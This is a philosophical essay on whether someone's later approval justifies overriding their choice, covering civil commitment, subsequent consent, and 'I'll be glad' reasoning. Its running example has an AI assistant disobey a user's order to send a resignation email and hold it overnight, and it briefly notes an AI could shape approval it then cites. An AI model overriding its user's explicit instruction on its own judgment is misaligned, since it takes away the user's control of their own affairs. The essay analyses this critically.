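# Can later approval justify overriding someone's choice? The thank-you theory of paternalism and the evidence on rationalization after the fact

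## What does it mean to justify an override by later approval?

Paternalism is overriding a person's choice (going against, blocking or undoing it) without their consent and for their own good. Parents, doctors and friends who do this often say, "You'll thank me later." The thank-you theory of paternalism treats that prediction as a justification. On its strictest reading, an override is permissible because the person will later approve of it. The theory goes back to the 1970s, when the debate was about children and psychiatric patients. It is now also relevant to AI systems that handle people's correspondence and money and can decline an instruction.

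Suppose a user writes a resignation letter at 2 a.m. after a bad day at work, tells an AI assistant with access to their email to send it to the manager at once, and goes to bed. The assistant holds the letter until morning. At eight the user rereads and deletes it, and a few days later thanks the assistant. Whether the thanks justify the delay depends on what the user meant by them and on whether later approval can affect the justification for a past act.

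### Paternalism and consent

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin gives three conditions for acting paternalistically: the act interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, the agent does it without that person's consent, and the agent does it only because they believe it will improve the person's welfare or otherwise promote the person's interests, values or good. The held letter meets the last two, provided the assistant was not also protecting the employer. It is less clear that holding the letter interfered with the user's liberty, because the user could have opened the mail program and sent it by hand. Dworkin leaves open a similar case, in which a wife hides her sleeping pills from a husband who may be suicidal. The user's instruction makes holding the letter look more like interference, because the user gave an order and went to sleep believing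 that the letter had gone.

"Override" is narrower than "paternalism" because it applies only when the person has made a choice. A doctor who withholds a grim diagnosis from a patient who never asked about it may be acting paternalistically, but has not overridden a choice.

Some overrides can be defended without appealing to later approval. Soft paternalists, in Dworkin's terminology, allow interference only to find out whether a person is acting voluntarily and knowledgeably. In John Stuart Mill's standard example, a man is about to step onto a damaged bridge and nobody can warn him in his language, so a bystander holds him back long enough to learn whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and still wants to cross, the bystander must let him go. A soft paternalist could defend the night's delay in the same way, so long as the assistant asked in the morning and then did what the user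 wanted. Hard paternalists think interference is sometimes permissible even when the person knows exactly what they are doing. They need a further justification, which later approval might provide.

Later approval is easy to confuse with consent, which comes in several forms. Prior consent is given before the act: the user might have told the assistant in January never to send mail written after midnight. Subsequent consent is given afterward, when a person who knows what happened gives up any claim to complain. Hypothetical consent is a claim about what someone would agree to under stated conditions, such as being sober and well informed, even if no one has actually agreed. Dworkin describes a contractualist defence of paternalism based on hypothetical consent, in which the legitimate interferences are those that all of us would accept given suitable knowledge and motivation. His example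 is a short-term intervention to prevent suicide, which people might accept because they know they are prone to depression.

### Three meanings of "thank you"

The user's message might express gladness, which is a preference that things turned out as they did. The user still has a job and prefers having it. Being glad about the outcome doesn't imply approval of what the assistant did. The user would be just as glad with nobody to thank, for example if the mail server had crashed at 2 a.m. and lost the letter.

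The message might instead express endorsement, the judgment that the decision to override was justified. Either endorsement or gladness can occur without the other. A user might be relieved to have kept the job and still think that an assistant has no business holding back outgoing mail. Another might stay on, find the job worse than ever and wish the letter had been sent, yet concede that anyone who had read that draft at that hour would have been right to wait.

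The third possibility is a waiver, or subsequent consent. The user gives up a complaint, and perhaps a claim to compensation, without necessarily being glad or thinking the assistant was right. An example is "You should have sent it, but never mind." People waive complaints because they are tired, fond of the offender, or think the matter is small, and we can learn little about the override from any of these reasons.

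Someone who says only "thank you" could mean any of these, and often has not worked out which. This matters for any evidence about later approval. If researchers ask former patients only whether they are glad they were in hospital, the answers do not show whether the patients think the hospital was entitled to keep them there.

At 2 a.m. the assistant could at best predict that the user would later approve. That prediction could guide its decision but might be wrong, and actual approval would come too late to guide it. If the assistant had excellent grounds to expect thanks but the user woke up furious, the override would still be justified under a theory based on predicted approval, but not under one based on actual approval. Predicted approval also differs from hypothetical consent, which is the claim that the user would agree if calm and fully informed. A prediction that the user will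 say thank you by Friday turns out false if they don't. Their failure to say it would not refute a claim of hypothetical consent, because they may never be calm or fully informed.

### Three jobs for later approval

The strongest claim about later approval is that it makes the override permissible. On this view, the assistant would have done wrong without the approval. The philosopher Rosemary Carter defended a theory of this kind, based on subsequent consent, in 1977.

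On a more modest view, later approval is only evidence that the override was justified. Some other fact made it right to hold the letter. Perhaps the user was drunk, had misread a message from the manager, or wanted above all to keep the health insurance that came with the job. The value of the user's thanks as evidence of such a fact depends on how likely the user would have been to say thank you even if the override had been a mistake.

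Finally, later approval might only remove the user's complaint. On this view, the assistant still acted wrongly, but the user has let it go. Similarly, a landowner who forgives a trespasser settles the matter between them, but the trespasser still entered without permission.

These three roles for approval have different implications if the thanks never comes. Suppose the user switches to a different assistant that week and never thinks about the letter again. If the override needed actual approval to be permissible, it lacks its justification. If approval was only evidence, the override is as right or wrong as it was before, but we have less evidence about which. If approval would have removed a complaint, any complaint the user had still stands.

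Each meaning of approval suits some of these jobs better than others. A waiver can remove a complaint, but it does little to show that the override was right. Gladness is evidence that the outcome was good for the user, which is only part of what would make the override right. Endorsement is a judgment about the decision itself, so it looks like the best candidate for justifying the override. But a person who endorses an override normally does so for reasons. If those reasons are good, they seem to be what justifies the override, and the person is reporting them by endorsing it. This is a standing difficulty for the strict thank-you theory.

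### Dworkin's wager

One origin of the theory is an early essay by Dworkin, also called "Paternalism" (1972). It describes parental paternalism as a wager by the parent that the child will later recognize the wisdom of the restrictions. A parent who insists on school, vaccinations and an early bedtime goes against the child's present wishes and counts on the child agreeing as an adult.

On this account, the child will come to recognize the wisdom of the restriction, so Dworkin had endorsement in mind and not mere gladness. The word "wager" also separates two questions that the phrase "you'll thank me later" runs together. Predicted approval bears on whether the parent was reasonable to place the bet, and actual approval settles whether the parent won, since a reasonable bet can still lose. Calling the restriction a wager does not by itself settle which kind of approval makes it permissible.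 A parent whose grown child remains bitter about the piano lessons might fairly say that approval had seemed likely.

The wager also depends on facts peculiar to childhood. A child cannot yet judge well but will normally learn to, so a competent judge will later be able to settle the bet. Mill, as Dworkin reports in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, put the burden of proof on those who resist paternalism towards a child, but on those who practise it towards an adult of sound mind. In 1972 Dworkin used hypothetical consent, rather than the wager, to justify paternalism towards adults. He asked what fully rational people would agree to in advance, and compared such agreement to an insurance policy against their own lapses. The parental case is also an awkward model for others because the parent does much to form the adult who will decide whether the bet paid off.

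### Stone's thank you theory

The name "thank-you theory" comes from a dispute in psychiatry over civil commitment. *Rethinking Civil Commitment* (Hawthorne and Ihlan, 2018) describes this as the legal process for hospitalizing people with serious mental illnesses, or requiring them to take treatment, without their consent. American states do this under the police power, which lets them protect the public from dangerous people, and under *parens patriae*, roughly the "parental power" of the law, which lets them care for people who cannot recognize their own best interests or act on them.

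For decades the second power dominated. *Paternalism, Civil Commitment and Illness Politics* (Arrigo, 1993) reports that from the 1930s through the 1960s, most states committed people on a "need for treatment" standard and gave physicians wide discretion. It puts the average daily population of state and county mental hospitals in 1955 at about 560,000. Conditions in the hospitals were often abominable. A California law of 1969 helped make dangerousness the central test across the country.

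Alan Stone, a psychiatrist who taught medicine and law at Harvard, thought the reformers were wrong to make dangerousness the test for civil commitment. According to Peele's (1976) review of Stone's 1975 monograph, *Mental Health and Law: A System in Transition*, Stone doubted that psychiatrists could predict dangerousness. He added that a strict dangerousness standard would release the patients the mental health system could treat and commit those it could not. He wanted to leave dangerous behaviour to the criminal law and base commitment on benefit to the patient, an approach he called the "Thank You Theory" of civil commitment. In Peele's paraphrase, the test is whether a former patient, once rational again, would say, "Thank you for incarcerating and treating me against my will."

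That is the slogan. The conditions are more demanding, and Jonas Robitscher, a psychiatrist and lawyer who also reviewed the book, quotes them from Stone's text. They come to this:

- The patient has a serious mental illness, and the diagnosis is reliable.
- The patient refuses treatment, and the refusal is incompetent.
- There is a reasonable expectation of treatment in a decent institution.
- A reasonable man, given the patient's illness and suffering, would give up some freedom in that particular institution in exchange for treatment with a known range of results in similar cases.

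Other writers later merged Stone's criteria with similar ones from the psychiatrist Loren Roth. The merged list also requires that the patient face major distress without treatment.

None of these conditions requires gratitude. A court could check them all on the day of admission, before the patient has recovered or thanked anybody, and researchers have done something close to that. *An empirical comparison of the Stone and dangerousness criteria for civil commitment* (1989) applied both Stone's criteria and those of Massachusetts law to 503 patients in an emergency setting. Contrary to expectations, Stone's criteria were stricter. Only 35 patients met them, and 32 of those were also committable under Massachusetts law, so the thank you theory would have allowed three more people to be committed.

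Under Stone's criteria, a commitment can be justified even if the patient is never grateful, and predicted gratitude is not enough to justify one. A patient who meets all of his conditions, recovers, and resents the hospital for life was still properly committed. A patient who competently refuses treatment cannot be forced to accept it, even if everyone who knows him is sure he would later be grateful. The criteria rest mainly on a finding of incompetence, which a soft paternalist would also require, and on the hypothetical consent of a reasonable person, who need not resemble the patient very much.

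Still, the name has some basis. On Peele's reading, Stone chose the conditions to secure the patient's later thanks. They include an assurance of effective treatment, for which Stone relied on better peer review among doctors. If Peele is right, the conditions are meant to predict gratitude, and surveys of former patients can test how well they do. For Robitscher, the prospect of benefit justifies commitment, "deserving" the patient's thanks, which a hospital can deserve even if the patient never gives them.

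Later writers have wavered in the same way. *Parens Patriae Considerations in the Commitment Process*, a study of how clinicians decide to seek commitment, bases the theory on an assumption about what a temporarily incompetent patient *will* do after recovering. *Christian Science and Competence to Make Treatment Choices* bases the "thank you" test on what the patient *would* theoretically agree to once competent. It places the test under a different legal standard, under which a guardian or judge tries to choose as this particular patient would have chosen if competent.

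The choice of standard can change whether an override is justified. Suppose a Christian Scientist, whose faith teaches healing through prayer, becomes psychotic and refuses medication. Stone's reasonable man might well accept the drugs, but the patient, once recovered and as devout as before, might not be grateful for them. To predict her response, a guardian has to decide which of her convictions are her own and which come from the illness, and the "thank you" test doesn't help with that.

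Stone's conditions apply fairly well to the resignation letter. If the user was drunk or distraught at 2 a.m., the insistence on sending the letter at once was arguably incompetent, and a reasonable person in that state would probably accept a six-hour delay for the chance to reread it. Those two findings largely defend the assistant's decision, and the later message adds little. But suppose the user works nights, was sober and wide awake, and had planned the resignation for months. The insistence is then competent, and holding the letter is not justified under Stone's criteria. If this user has second thoughts by morning and thanks the assistant, any justification for the delay has to come from the thank-you alone.

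## Can consent be given after the fact?

Carter's philosophical theory in *Justifying Paternalism* (1977) might justify an override where Stone's criteria do not. She argued that the person's actual consent justifies an override, and that this consent can be given afterwards.

### Carter's principle

Carter's argument starts from rights. An adult has a prima facie right to non-interference, meaning a right that stands unless something defeats it, and the adult's own consent can defeat it. Writers in this debate call that "alienating" the right. Carter claimed to have found a condition that is both necessary and sufficient for justified paternalism. Its central clauses, which Van De Veer (1979), in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*, quotes, require one of the following:

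- Before the interference, the person explicitly consents to it.
- After the interference, the person explicitly consents to it, or is disposed to consent on request or on receiving a relevant piece of information.

The words about disposition cover people who are never asked. If the user switches to a different assistant and forgets the letter, but would have said "fine by me" if asked, Carter can count the delay as justified. The words also cover someone who is still angry because he lacks a fact, such as a man who doesn't yet know that the bridge was damaged. This brings her theory closer to hypothetical consent, though she is asking about the real person afterwards, with one fact added, rather than an idealized, fully rational version of them.

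Not all later consent can justify paternalism. In her earlier thesis, *A justification of paternalism*, Carter (1974) excluded consent gained by "warping" the subject's preferences or based on missing information or a logical error. According to Phipps-Morgan (2012), in *Autonomy and Paternalism*, the 1977 article similarly bars the person who interferes from brainwashing the subject, distorting the subject's desires or beliefs, or withholding relevant facts to get consent. Without this restriction, anyone able to change people's minds could justify any override by doing so.

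Someone deciding whether to override a choice has to predict whether the person will later approve. According to Koenig's master's thesis, which surveys the debate, Carter offered six criteria for making that prediction. One is whether the act fits the person's permanent aims and preferences. Phipps-Morgan objects that nobody can guarantee in advance that an aim is permanent, whereas the person can simply state their present choice. If the point is to respect the person's will, it seems odd to prefer the less certain evidence of it.

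Critics attacked the theory soon after it appeared, and three decades later most philosophers who mentioned it did so only to dismiss it. Chwang (2009) tried to revive it in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, arguing that each objection applies either to both prior and later consent or to neither. Since everyone accepts that prior consent can make an act permissible, he concludes that later consent can too. He responds to the worry that people remember experiences too favorably by noting that they can also be too optimistic beforehand.

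### Giving up a right backwards in time

Van De Veer's basic objection is that a person keeps a right until they give it up. If the user had a right at 2 a.m. that the assistant send the letter, and gave it up only at 8 a.m., then the assistant was violating that right all night, and it is hard to see how the user's later decision could change that. Van De Veer called the idea that it could "surpassingly mysterious" and wondered whether it required backward causation.

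The timing of later consent is less of a problem than it sounds. A lottery ticket bought on Monday is a winning ticket because of Friday's draw, even though the draw doesn't change what happened on Monday. Past events often acquire new descriptions in this way. The question is whether "permissible" is a description that an act can acquire later.

Chwang's answer depends on what consent is. He thinks both supporters and critics of the theory wrongly treated later consent as a kind of gratitude. Dworkin described the parent's wager in terms of what the child will come to "welcome", and Carter linked later consent to approval. This made the theory easy for Van De Veer to attack. In his 1986 book, he imagined thugs knocking out a passenger, who then misses a flight. The plane explodes and kills everyone on board. The passenger is grateful to have missed it, but has hardly consented to being knocked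 out.

Chwang agrees about the passenger, but says the case shows only that gratitude is not consent. To be grateful for something, or to welcome it, is to want it, and people often consent to what they don't want, as when someone agrees to eat at a friend's favourite restaurant while wanting to go to their own. One might reply that, all things considered, this person does want the friend's restaurant. Chwang answers that the person's first choice is to insist on their own restaurant and get it, their second is to concede, and their last is to insist, lose and eat alone. They concede to avoid the risk of eating alone, but they still prefer their own restaurant.

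Chwang argues that consent involves not minding. A person who doesn't mind an act has considered it and gives up the right to press charges or demand compensation, though they may still wish it had never happened. Having no attitude toward the act is not enough. In his example, a graduate student cited an unpublished draft of Chwang's and then asked permission. Chwang had no desire to see the draft cited, but he didn't mind, and said so. The passenger, by contrast, is glad of the outcome but can still sue the thugs. Similarly, if a prankster throws a bag into a river just after a poisonous scorpion has crawled into it, the owner can be glad to be rid of the scorpion and still claim compensation for the ruined belongings.

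Applied to the resignation case, Chwang's argument defends the waiver and does not address gladness. It therefore gives little support to anyone who says "you'll thank me later", because on his account thanks are irrelevant to consent. A user who thanks the assistant warmly and then demands a refund, for example, has not consented.

Chwang also has an answer to Van De Veer. There is nothing strange about not minding something that has already happened, and Chwang thinks not minding is also what gives prior consent its force. This shows that the attitude can exist after the act, but it doesn't yet show that the attitude has the same force then.

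### What if the person dies first?

A person may never consent to having their choice overridden. Van De Veer pointed out that they may be struck by lightning or a car before they can, so if later consent is what justifies the override, its morality depends on chance. In *Paternalism and Consent*, Husak gives the example of Billy, a four-year-old whose father withholds ice cream until he eats his vegetables. A bus kills Billy before he is old enough to have a view about this. Husak says the father's decision was surely still justified.

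Chwang replies by distinguishing two standards for judging acts. On a factual standard, whether an act is right depends on how things actually are or turn out. On an evidential standard, it depends on what the agent could reasonably expect. If someone saves a drowning child who grows up to be the next Hitler, the rescue is wrong by a factual utilitarian standard and right by an evidential one.

Chwang then argues that the objection judges prior and later consent by different standards. If we judge by the facts, prior consent is open to chance too. A patient may refuse surgery while a malicious meddler fakes evidence of consent, so that the surgeon operates without it. If we judge by the available evidence, the deceived surgeon does nothing wrong, but neither does someone who overrides a choice on excellent evidence that the person will later consent, even if the person dies before doing so.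 Chwang grants that later consent may be harder to predict. He takes that as a reason to act on it less often, and thinks it is predictable enough in some cases, such as Mill's man on the bridge.

The two cases have the same structure, but the verdicts are not equally believable. It makes sense to say that the deceived surgeon did something wrong without being to blame, because the patient refused surgery and was operated on anyway. It is hard to believe that a bus accident could mean Billy's father wronged him over the vegetables.

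The evidential standard avoids that result, but it gives up the actual consent on which Carter built her theory. Chwang himself says that on this standard consent, strictly speaking, "conveys no power at all", since the authority comes from the justified expectation of consent. This makes it a theory of predicted approval.

A surgeon whose patient seems to have consented has better grounds for expecting consent than someone who overrides a person's choice and expects consent despite what that person has just said.

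Husak has a more basic disagreement with Chwang. He thinks Billy's later opinion would be irrelevant even if his father could predict it perfectly, because a father deciding what to do at dinner needs reasons that exist at the time. Husak lists five: the intrusion is small, health is plainly valuable, withholding ice cream is likely to work, a four-year-old is badly placed to decide, and a parent is the right person to step in. If these hold, neither Billy's loud protests nor resentment at thirty would defeat them. But it is hard to see why his thanks at thirty should justify the decision if most of them fail. Chwang's two standards do not answer this argument, because it does not depend on uncertainty about Billy's later opinion.

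### Changes of mind

A person may also give consent after the fact and later withdraw it. The philosopher Tziporah Kasachkoff asked what to say about someone who becomes grateful for an override but regrets it after their values change again. She wondered whether there was any limit to how many times such reversals could change our judgment of what was done to that person years ago.

Chwang replies that people also waver before an act, and that following their latest word does not always work. Someone may have said no yesterday while sober and yes a moment ago while drunk. He mentions Joel Feinberg's proposal to follow the decision the person made most voluntarily, but doubts it because of another example. A creature that has always liked its red hat has one lucid five-minute spell, decides the hat is demeaning, and orders that nobody ever let it wear the hat again. Chwang admits he doesn't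 know what to do about the hat, but argues that believers in prior consent don't know either.

Prior consent is easier to settle, because whatever the person has said before, they usually either agree or don't at the moment of the act. Later consent can change for the rest of the person's life. The piano lessons could be permissible when the child is twenty, wrong at thirty and permissible again at fifty, with the parent doing nothing further. Chwang mentions a mirror-image rule for later consent, which would count only the first possible moment after the act. This would stop the reversals, but it would also exclude most of the cases people want the theory to justify, because a child or a patient is often angriest just after the override, and recovered patients are supposed to come round later.

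### Brainwashing and the causes of consent

Suppose a mad scientist does something to bystanders and then brainwashes them into consenting to it. Their consent doesn't seem to justify what the scientist did. A cult also doesn't seem justified in restricting its children just because it instils beliefs that will make them approve of the restrictions. But ordinary parents do something similar whenever they bring up a child to appreciate the rules they imposed.

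If the victims had an opinion before the brainwashing, Chwang treats the case as another change of mind, in which the earlier opinion clearly counts for more. The children never had an earlier opinion, so for them he looks at what caused their later one. Brainwashing is illegitimate because it bypasses a person's rational faculties, whereas the man pulled back from the bridge uses his own judgment to decide whether he minds. Brainwashing someone *before* an act invalidates consent in the same way, so again Chwang sees no special problem for later consent. He leaves the exact line between good and bad causes "nebulous" and says a theorist of consent will eventually have to work it out.

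When consent comes after an override, the override is usually one of its causes. Unlike a patient's answer before surgery, a former patient's answer about a forced hospital stay is partly a product of the stay, the treatment and how the staff explained it. Anyone who uses the theory therefore has to decide which of these influences are acceptable.

Whether an intervention bypasses reason doesn't seem to be the right test either. An antipsychotic drug doesn't work by giving the patient arguments, yet a patient who recovers on medication and then approves is the case Stone's theory was designed for. A skilled talker can engage someone's reason at every step and still mislead them by choosing which facts to mention. Carter's ban on withholding information rules out this kind of deception, but it doesn't explain how a drug that restores judgment differs from one that makes people agreeable. We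 probably can't explain that without saying what good judgment is.

Whether a preference formed under unjust pressure can support effective consent depends on how the pressure worked on the person, not only on whether it was wrong. The Blog of the APA's *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (2026) discusses someone whose society offers so little information that they come to believe an unproductive life is worthless, and who prefers surgery on that basis. Their consent seems less than fully effective. Yet the article holds that some preferences formed under unjust pressure can support effective consent, and it introduces the case of Holt, who has never wanted children but whose society and partner press hard for a child.

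Many cases also fall between being brainwashed into consent and being given a reason to consent. People often stop minding something because it is over and nothing can be done about it. Carter's exclusions and Chwang's remarks leave unclear whether that kind of consent counts. If it does, the theory may justify almost any override that people get used to. If it doesn't, much of the later consent that people actually give may not justify anything. The theory needs an answer to determine which overrides are justified.

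### Sexual assault and refusal at the time

In the strongest objection, Don Juan has sex with women who refuse, expecting with good reason that they will change their attitude afterwards. This is rape even if they later approve.

Chwang gives two replies. He suspects that people imagine the women welcoming the encounter in retrospect, which would be gratitude and not consent. He also writes that if a woman never welcomes it but later does not mind it, then "arguably Don Juan was permitted after all". Few readers will accept this, because whether a man raped a woman does not depend on whether she later gives up her complaint.

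In his second reply, Chwang grants that Don Juan acts wrongly and says that sex needs special rules. Suppose a woman consents on Monday to sex on Tuesday, then refuses on Tuesday. Going ahead would also be rape, but nobody concludes from this that prior consent is never valid. Chwang infers that in sexual matters a refusal outweighs consent given at other times. He contrasts this with a contract to sell a collection of Beatles albums for $50, where a change of mind may deserve less protection.

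But refusal seems to have this power well outside sex. In *Fickle Consent*, Dougherty describes Alfred, who has long wanted an earring and asks a friend to pierce his ear. On the day, Alfred loses his nerve and says no. The friend knows that Alfred always does this and will later say that the piercing would have been fine. It would still be wrong to pierce his ear. Dougherty says the same about Bethany, who withdraws her neighbour's permission to cross her lawn because she wrongly blames the neighbour for a missing garden gnome. The neighbour can prove who took it, but must keep off the lawn until she changes her mind. Dougherty concludes that, outside binding contracts, a well-formed refusal at the time takes priority over the person's consent at any other time, though other considerations can outweigh it, such as an angry mob chasing the neighbour. He explains this priority by the usefulness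 of having such a rule. Autonomy alone would not explain it, because Alfred's past decisions are as much his own as his present ones.

Chwang's method can also be used against him. If later consent is exactly as good as prior consent, and prior consent is no good once the person has withdrawn it, then later consent should be no good against a refusal at the time. Parity holds best where the person has said nothing either way, perhaps because they were absent or unconscious. Chwang's graduate student example fits this description, since Chwang had not told him not to cite the draft. But an override, by definition, goes against a choice, so the parity argument is weakest in the cases that the thank-you theory is about.

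One response is that some refusals are not well formed. Dougherty allows that a surgeon operating without anaesthetic might continue when a patient who agreed beforehand begs, in pain and terror, for the surgery to stop. Sun (2025), in *Can Consent Be Irrevocable?*, disagrees. Her main example is real. In a video that went viral in 2013, Jessica stands on a cliff, attached to a rope swing, and repeatedly tells her boyfriend Clayton not to push her. He pushes her anyway. In a later interview, she said she had told him that morning to push her if she could not jump, and that she was glad afterwards that he had. Sun thinks Clayton seriously wronged her despite her earlier consent and later gladness.

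Sun thinks fear is a good reason to withdraw consent. If a woman agrees to sex knowing she will be afraid, and then becomes too afraid to go through with it, her terror makes it worse for her partner to go on. Sun would set a high standard for giving consent and a low one for withdrawing it, because wrongly touching someone is a worse mistake than wrongly holding back. She limits her argument to serious matters involving the body, and accepts that consent about property may work differently.

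Even if Dougherty is right about the surgeon, this doesn't help the thank-you theory much. When a refusal doesn't count because the person was delirious or drunk, the delirium or drunkenness is most of what justifies overriding it, as it is for soft paternalists. Later consent might confirm that the refusal was out of character, but it would not be the reason the refusal didn't count.

### Is a waiver a permission?

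Chwang's account also requires that giving up a complaint after an act amounts to permitting the act. There is reason to doubt this, because if the user's waiver at eight o'clock meant that the assistant had been entitled to hold the letter all along, the user would have had no complaint to give up.

Even in advance, someone can give up a claim to compensation without giving permission. A landowner might tell her neighbour, "Keep off my lawn, though I'd never take you to court over it." She doesn't mind in Chwang's "operational sense", which means giving up the right to press charges or demand compensation. Chwang could answer that she still minds because not minding includes something more, like telling the neighbour to go ahead, but then it is doubtful that anyone can do it once the neighbour has crossed.

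Drawing on Kasachkoff, Gunderson (2008) argues in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons* that if someone steals your property and you later approve, the theft does not become a loan. Gunderson adds that rights would offer little protection if people had to wait to find out whether consent would be given. A right to refuse treatment is useful because it lets the doctor know before acting what is not allowed.

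Sun tests the same idea with a patient who needs surgery on a broken nose and tells the surgeon not to do any cosmetic work. The surgeon, an excellent judge of who will like the results, does it anyway. The patient loves his new nose and won't press charges. Chwang could say that much of this is gratitude, so Sun changes the story. Now the patient wakes up upset, though not enough to sue, and after some years he no longer minds. On Chwang's account this looks like consent, and the surgeon, who could have predicted it, did nothing wrong. Sun finds this implausible, and it's hard not to agree. Chwang might say that surgery, like sex, needs special rules, but then the exceptions would cover most of what people do to each other's bodies, including forced hospital treatment.

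Sun still thinks an override can be right. A family may have to commit a suicidal relative to hospital while the relative begs them not to, though she says they are left with something like guilt. This suggests a more modest role for later consent. A relative who recovers and says "I don't hold it against you" can give up a complaint against the family, but whether they were right to call the hospital depends on what they knew at the time.

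### Deferred consent in emergency research

The established practice of deferred consent in emergency research looks like a counterexample. Researchers testing a treatment for cardiac arrest cannot ask an unconscious patient to join the trial, and often have only minutes to begin. They enrol the patient, start the treatment and ask the patient or a relative for consent later. Chwang mentions that later consent could justify emergency research without any appeal to paternalism.

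The rules for emergency research suggest that consent cannot be given after the fact. Under the European Union's 2014 clinical trials regulation, investigators may enrol a patient in an emergency without consent only if they cannot get it in time from the patient or a legal representative. They must have scientific grounds to expect a direct benefit to the patient, and the trial may add only minimal risk and burden compared with standard treatment. The investigator must also certify that they know of no earlier objection by the patient. All of these conditions must be met at enrolment. Afterwards, the investigators must seek consent for the patient to *continue* in the trial. If the patient or representative refuses, the investigators must tell them that they can object to the use of data already collected.

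According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, one person consents to another's act under a certain description. On a deferred-consent form, that description covers continued participation and use of the data, so the consent still comes before what it authorizes. The emergency provisions and the trial's prior approval, not the signature, authorized the injection the patient received in the ambulance, and the enrolment remains lawful if the patient later refuses or dies without answering. The US Food and Drug Administration's 1996 rule more accurately calls the arrangement an exception from informed consent. It requires researchers to consult the community beforehand and to tell patients or their families, as soon as feasible, that they may end the patient's participation.

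*Weak Paternalism*, on The Victorian Web, treats Mill's bridge in much the same way. If the man who was stopped from crossing later objects, others may not stop him again, but his objection does not make the first interference wrong, so long as nobody knew he would object.

Deferred consent is also a poor model for overriding a choice, because researchers don't enroll patients who are known to object. In the resignation letter case, the user had already made their wishes known by giving an order. When the user reads the letter at eight and says "delete it", the assistant has ordinary consent to delete it, but that consent doesn't apply retroactively to what the assistant did overnight.

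## Does the fact that someone will be glad justify overriding them?

Chwang's defence of later consent leaves gladness aside, but people who say "you'll thank me later" are usually predicting that the other person will be glad. People also make this prediction about themselves. Someone who would rather stay on the sofa goes for a run because they know they'll be glad they went, and this seems sensible. If people can rely on expected gladness when making their own choices, perhaps parents, doctors and assistants can rely on it when they override somebody else's.

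### Finishing a paper and leaving a baby deaf

Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, describes an evening when she had to choose between working on a paper and going to a movie. She realized that if she worked, she would be glad the next day that she had, and concluded that she should work. Here too, being glad means preferring that things turned out as they did, not feeling happy.

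Harman's harder case concerns the parents of a deaf baby, Stevie, who could get him a cochlear implant that would let him understand speech and grow up among hearing people. The parents have deaf friends who don't wish they had been cured in infancy. Deafness has shaped these friends' interests, friendships and personalities. The parents can foresee that without the implant Stevie will become an adult like this, that they will love him as he is, and that they will be glad they turned the implant down. By the reasoning that kept Harman at her desk, they should turn it down. She thinks this reasoning is bad in the parents' case, although it has the same form as her own.

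Some failures of this form are easy to explain. A drug might make people delighted with terrible choices, including the choice to take the drug. An explorer might find misleading evidence of a great discovery and wrongly conclude that the expedition was worth the expense. But Stevie's parents would be neither irrational nor misinformed. They could even admit that his life would have gone better with the implant and still not wish he had received it, because the adult they love would have been so different.

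Harman's explanation is that love can make a preference reasonable, and the parents don't yet love the adult Stevie will become. When he is twenty, their love for him as he is gives them a reason to prefer the past that produced him. While he is a baby, they have no such reason, so they have to ask which life would be better for him. The same reasoning applies to a fourteen-year-old in ordinary circumstances who is considering having a child. If she has one, she will love it and won't wish she had waited. At thirty, she can reasonably feel this way and still think she ought to have waited. Her future love gives her no reason to conceive at fourteen.

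These cases are counterexamples to a principle that Harman calls Reflection for Desires. According to this principle, a person should prefer something now if she reasonably believes that she will later reasonably prefer it, and that she won't then be in a worse position to know the facts or judge what is valuable. Some philosophers accept a similar principle for beliefs, on which we should treat our better-informed future selves as experts. Even if they are right, the principle doesn't carry over to preferences. Beliefs always aim at the truth, which stays the same, but what someone can reasonably prefer depends partly on whom they love and what sort of person they have become. Someone who has come through a terrible ordeal may reasonably be glad of the character it gave them, but it would be odd to hope for one later this year.

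The inference about the paper works because a single fact supports both its premise and its conclusion. Things will go better if she works, which is why she will be glad and also why she should work. Her gladness indicates that working is the right choice without making it right. Harman therefore treats "I'll be glad I did it" as a good but defeasible reason to believe that one should do something. Her partial list of defeaters has four entries:

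- The gladness would be unreasonable.
- It would result from misleading evidence.
- It would arise from love for, or attachment to, someone.
- It would arise because the person could not identify with who they would otherwise have been.

Reports from people who have lived through an experience need the same scrutiny. In *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* (2015), Harman suggests asking them for their reasons. A mother who says parenthood improved her life may mean only that she can't imagine being without her son. Her judgment is better evidence if she can say what she gained, what she gave up and what her life would probably have been like otherwise.

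The deafness case depends partly on a disputed value judgment. Harman thinks it is considerably worse to be deaf than to hear. In *Transforming Others*, Howard (2015) sees no sufficient reason to think Stevie's life as a whole would go better with the implant, and notes that many deaf people object to the word "cure". The fourteen-year-old example avoids this dispute and is enough to refute the principle.

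On this account, gladness is at most evidence that an override was right, and that evidence is weakest when the override changes the person most. If a former patient is glad she spent a month in hospital because she can sleep and work again, she is reporting a benefit her doctors could have aimed at. If she is glad because she met her husband on the ward, her gladness is just as reasonable, but it doesn't bear on whether they should have admitted her.

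### Rawls's involuntary conversion

The political philosopher John Rawls gave later approval a limited role in justifying paternalism. He thought that when we decide for people who can't look after their own interests, we must be able to argue that they would accept our decision once they had developed or recovered their reason. But he denied that such acceptance is enough. In his example, a psychological process would convert two people of sound mind to each other's religious beliefs against their wishes. Both would come to hold their new beliefs conscientiously, but Rawls thought we still may not subject them to the process. He also required that the person's reason or will had evidently failed, and that any intervention respect justice and the person's more permanent aims, so far as we know them.

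The former believer is glad to have lost the faith that the new believer is glad to have gained, so their approval can't show that either belief is better. If later approval were enough to justify overriding people, someone could convert them both, convert them back the following year, and be justified each time.

In Howard's version, a psychiatrist is considering shock therapy that would replace a patient's philosophical belief with another. If we ask why the treatment is permissible, the psychiatrist answers that the patient will be glad of it. If we ask why she will be glad, the psychiatrist can only say that she will have had the treatment. This explains her approval but doesn't justify the treatment. An AI system that aims at later approval, and can influence it, could fall into the same circular reasoning.

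Howard nevertheless thinks that Rawls dismisses later approval too quickly. All our values have causes, including our upbringing, relationships and bodies, and we don't usually discount a value because we can trace it to something that happened to us. If the therapy just implants approval, that approval does nothing to justify the treatment. But the patient might develop new values over time and be able to defend them with reasons that don't mention the therapy. Chwang's test for brainwashing was whether the cause bypassed someone's reason, whereas Howard gives more weight to the reasons the person can offer now.

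The best example in favour of this reply is education, which shapes children's values without their consent. A woman who loves music because her parents made her practise the piano can explain what is good about playing it, and we can assess her explanation without knowing how she learned. If a later judgment never counted when the intervention had caused it, no adult could vouch for their own schooling.

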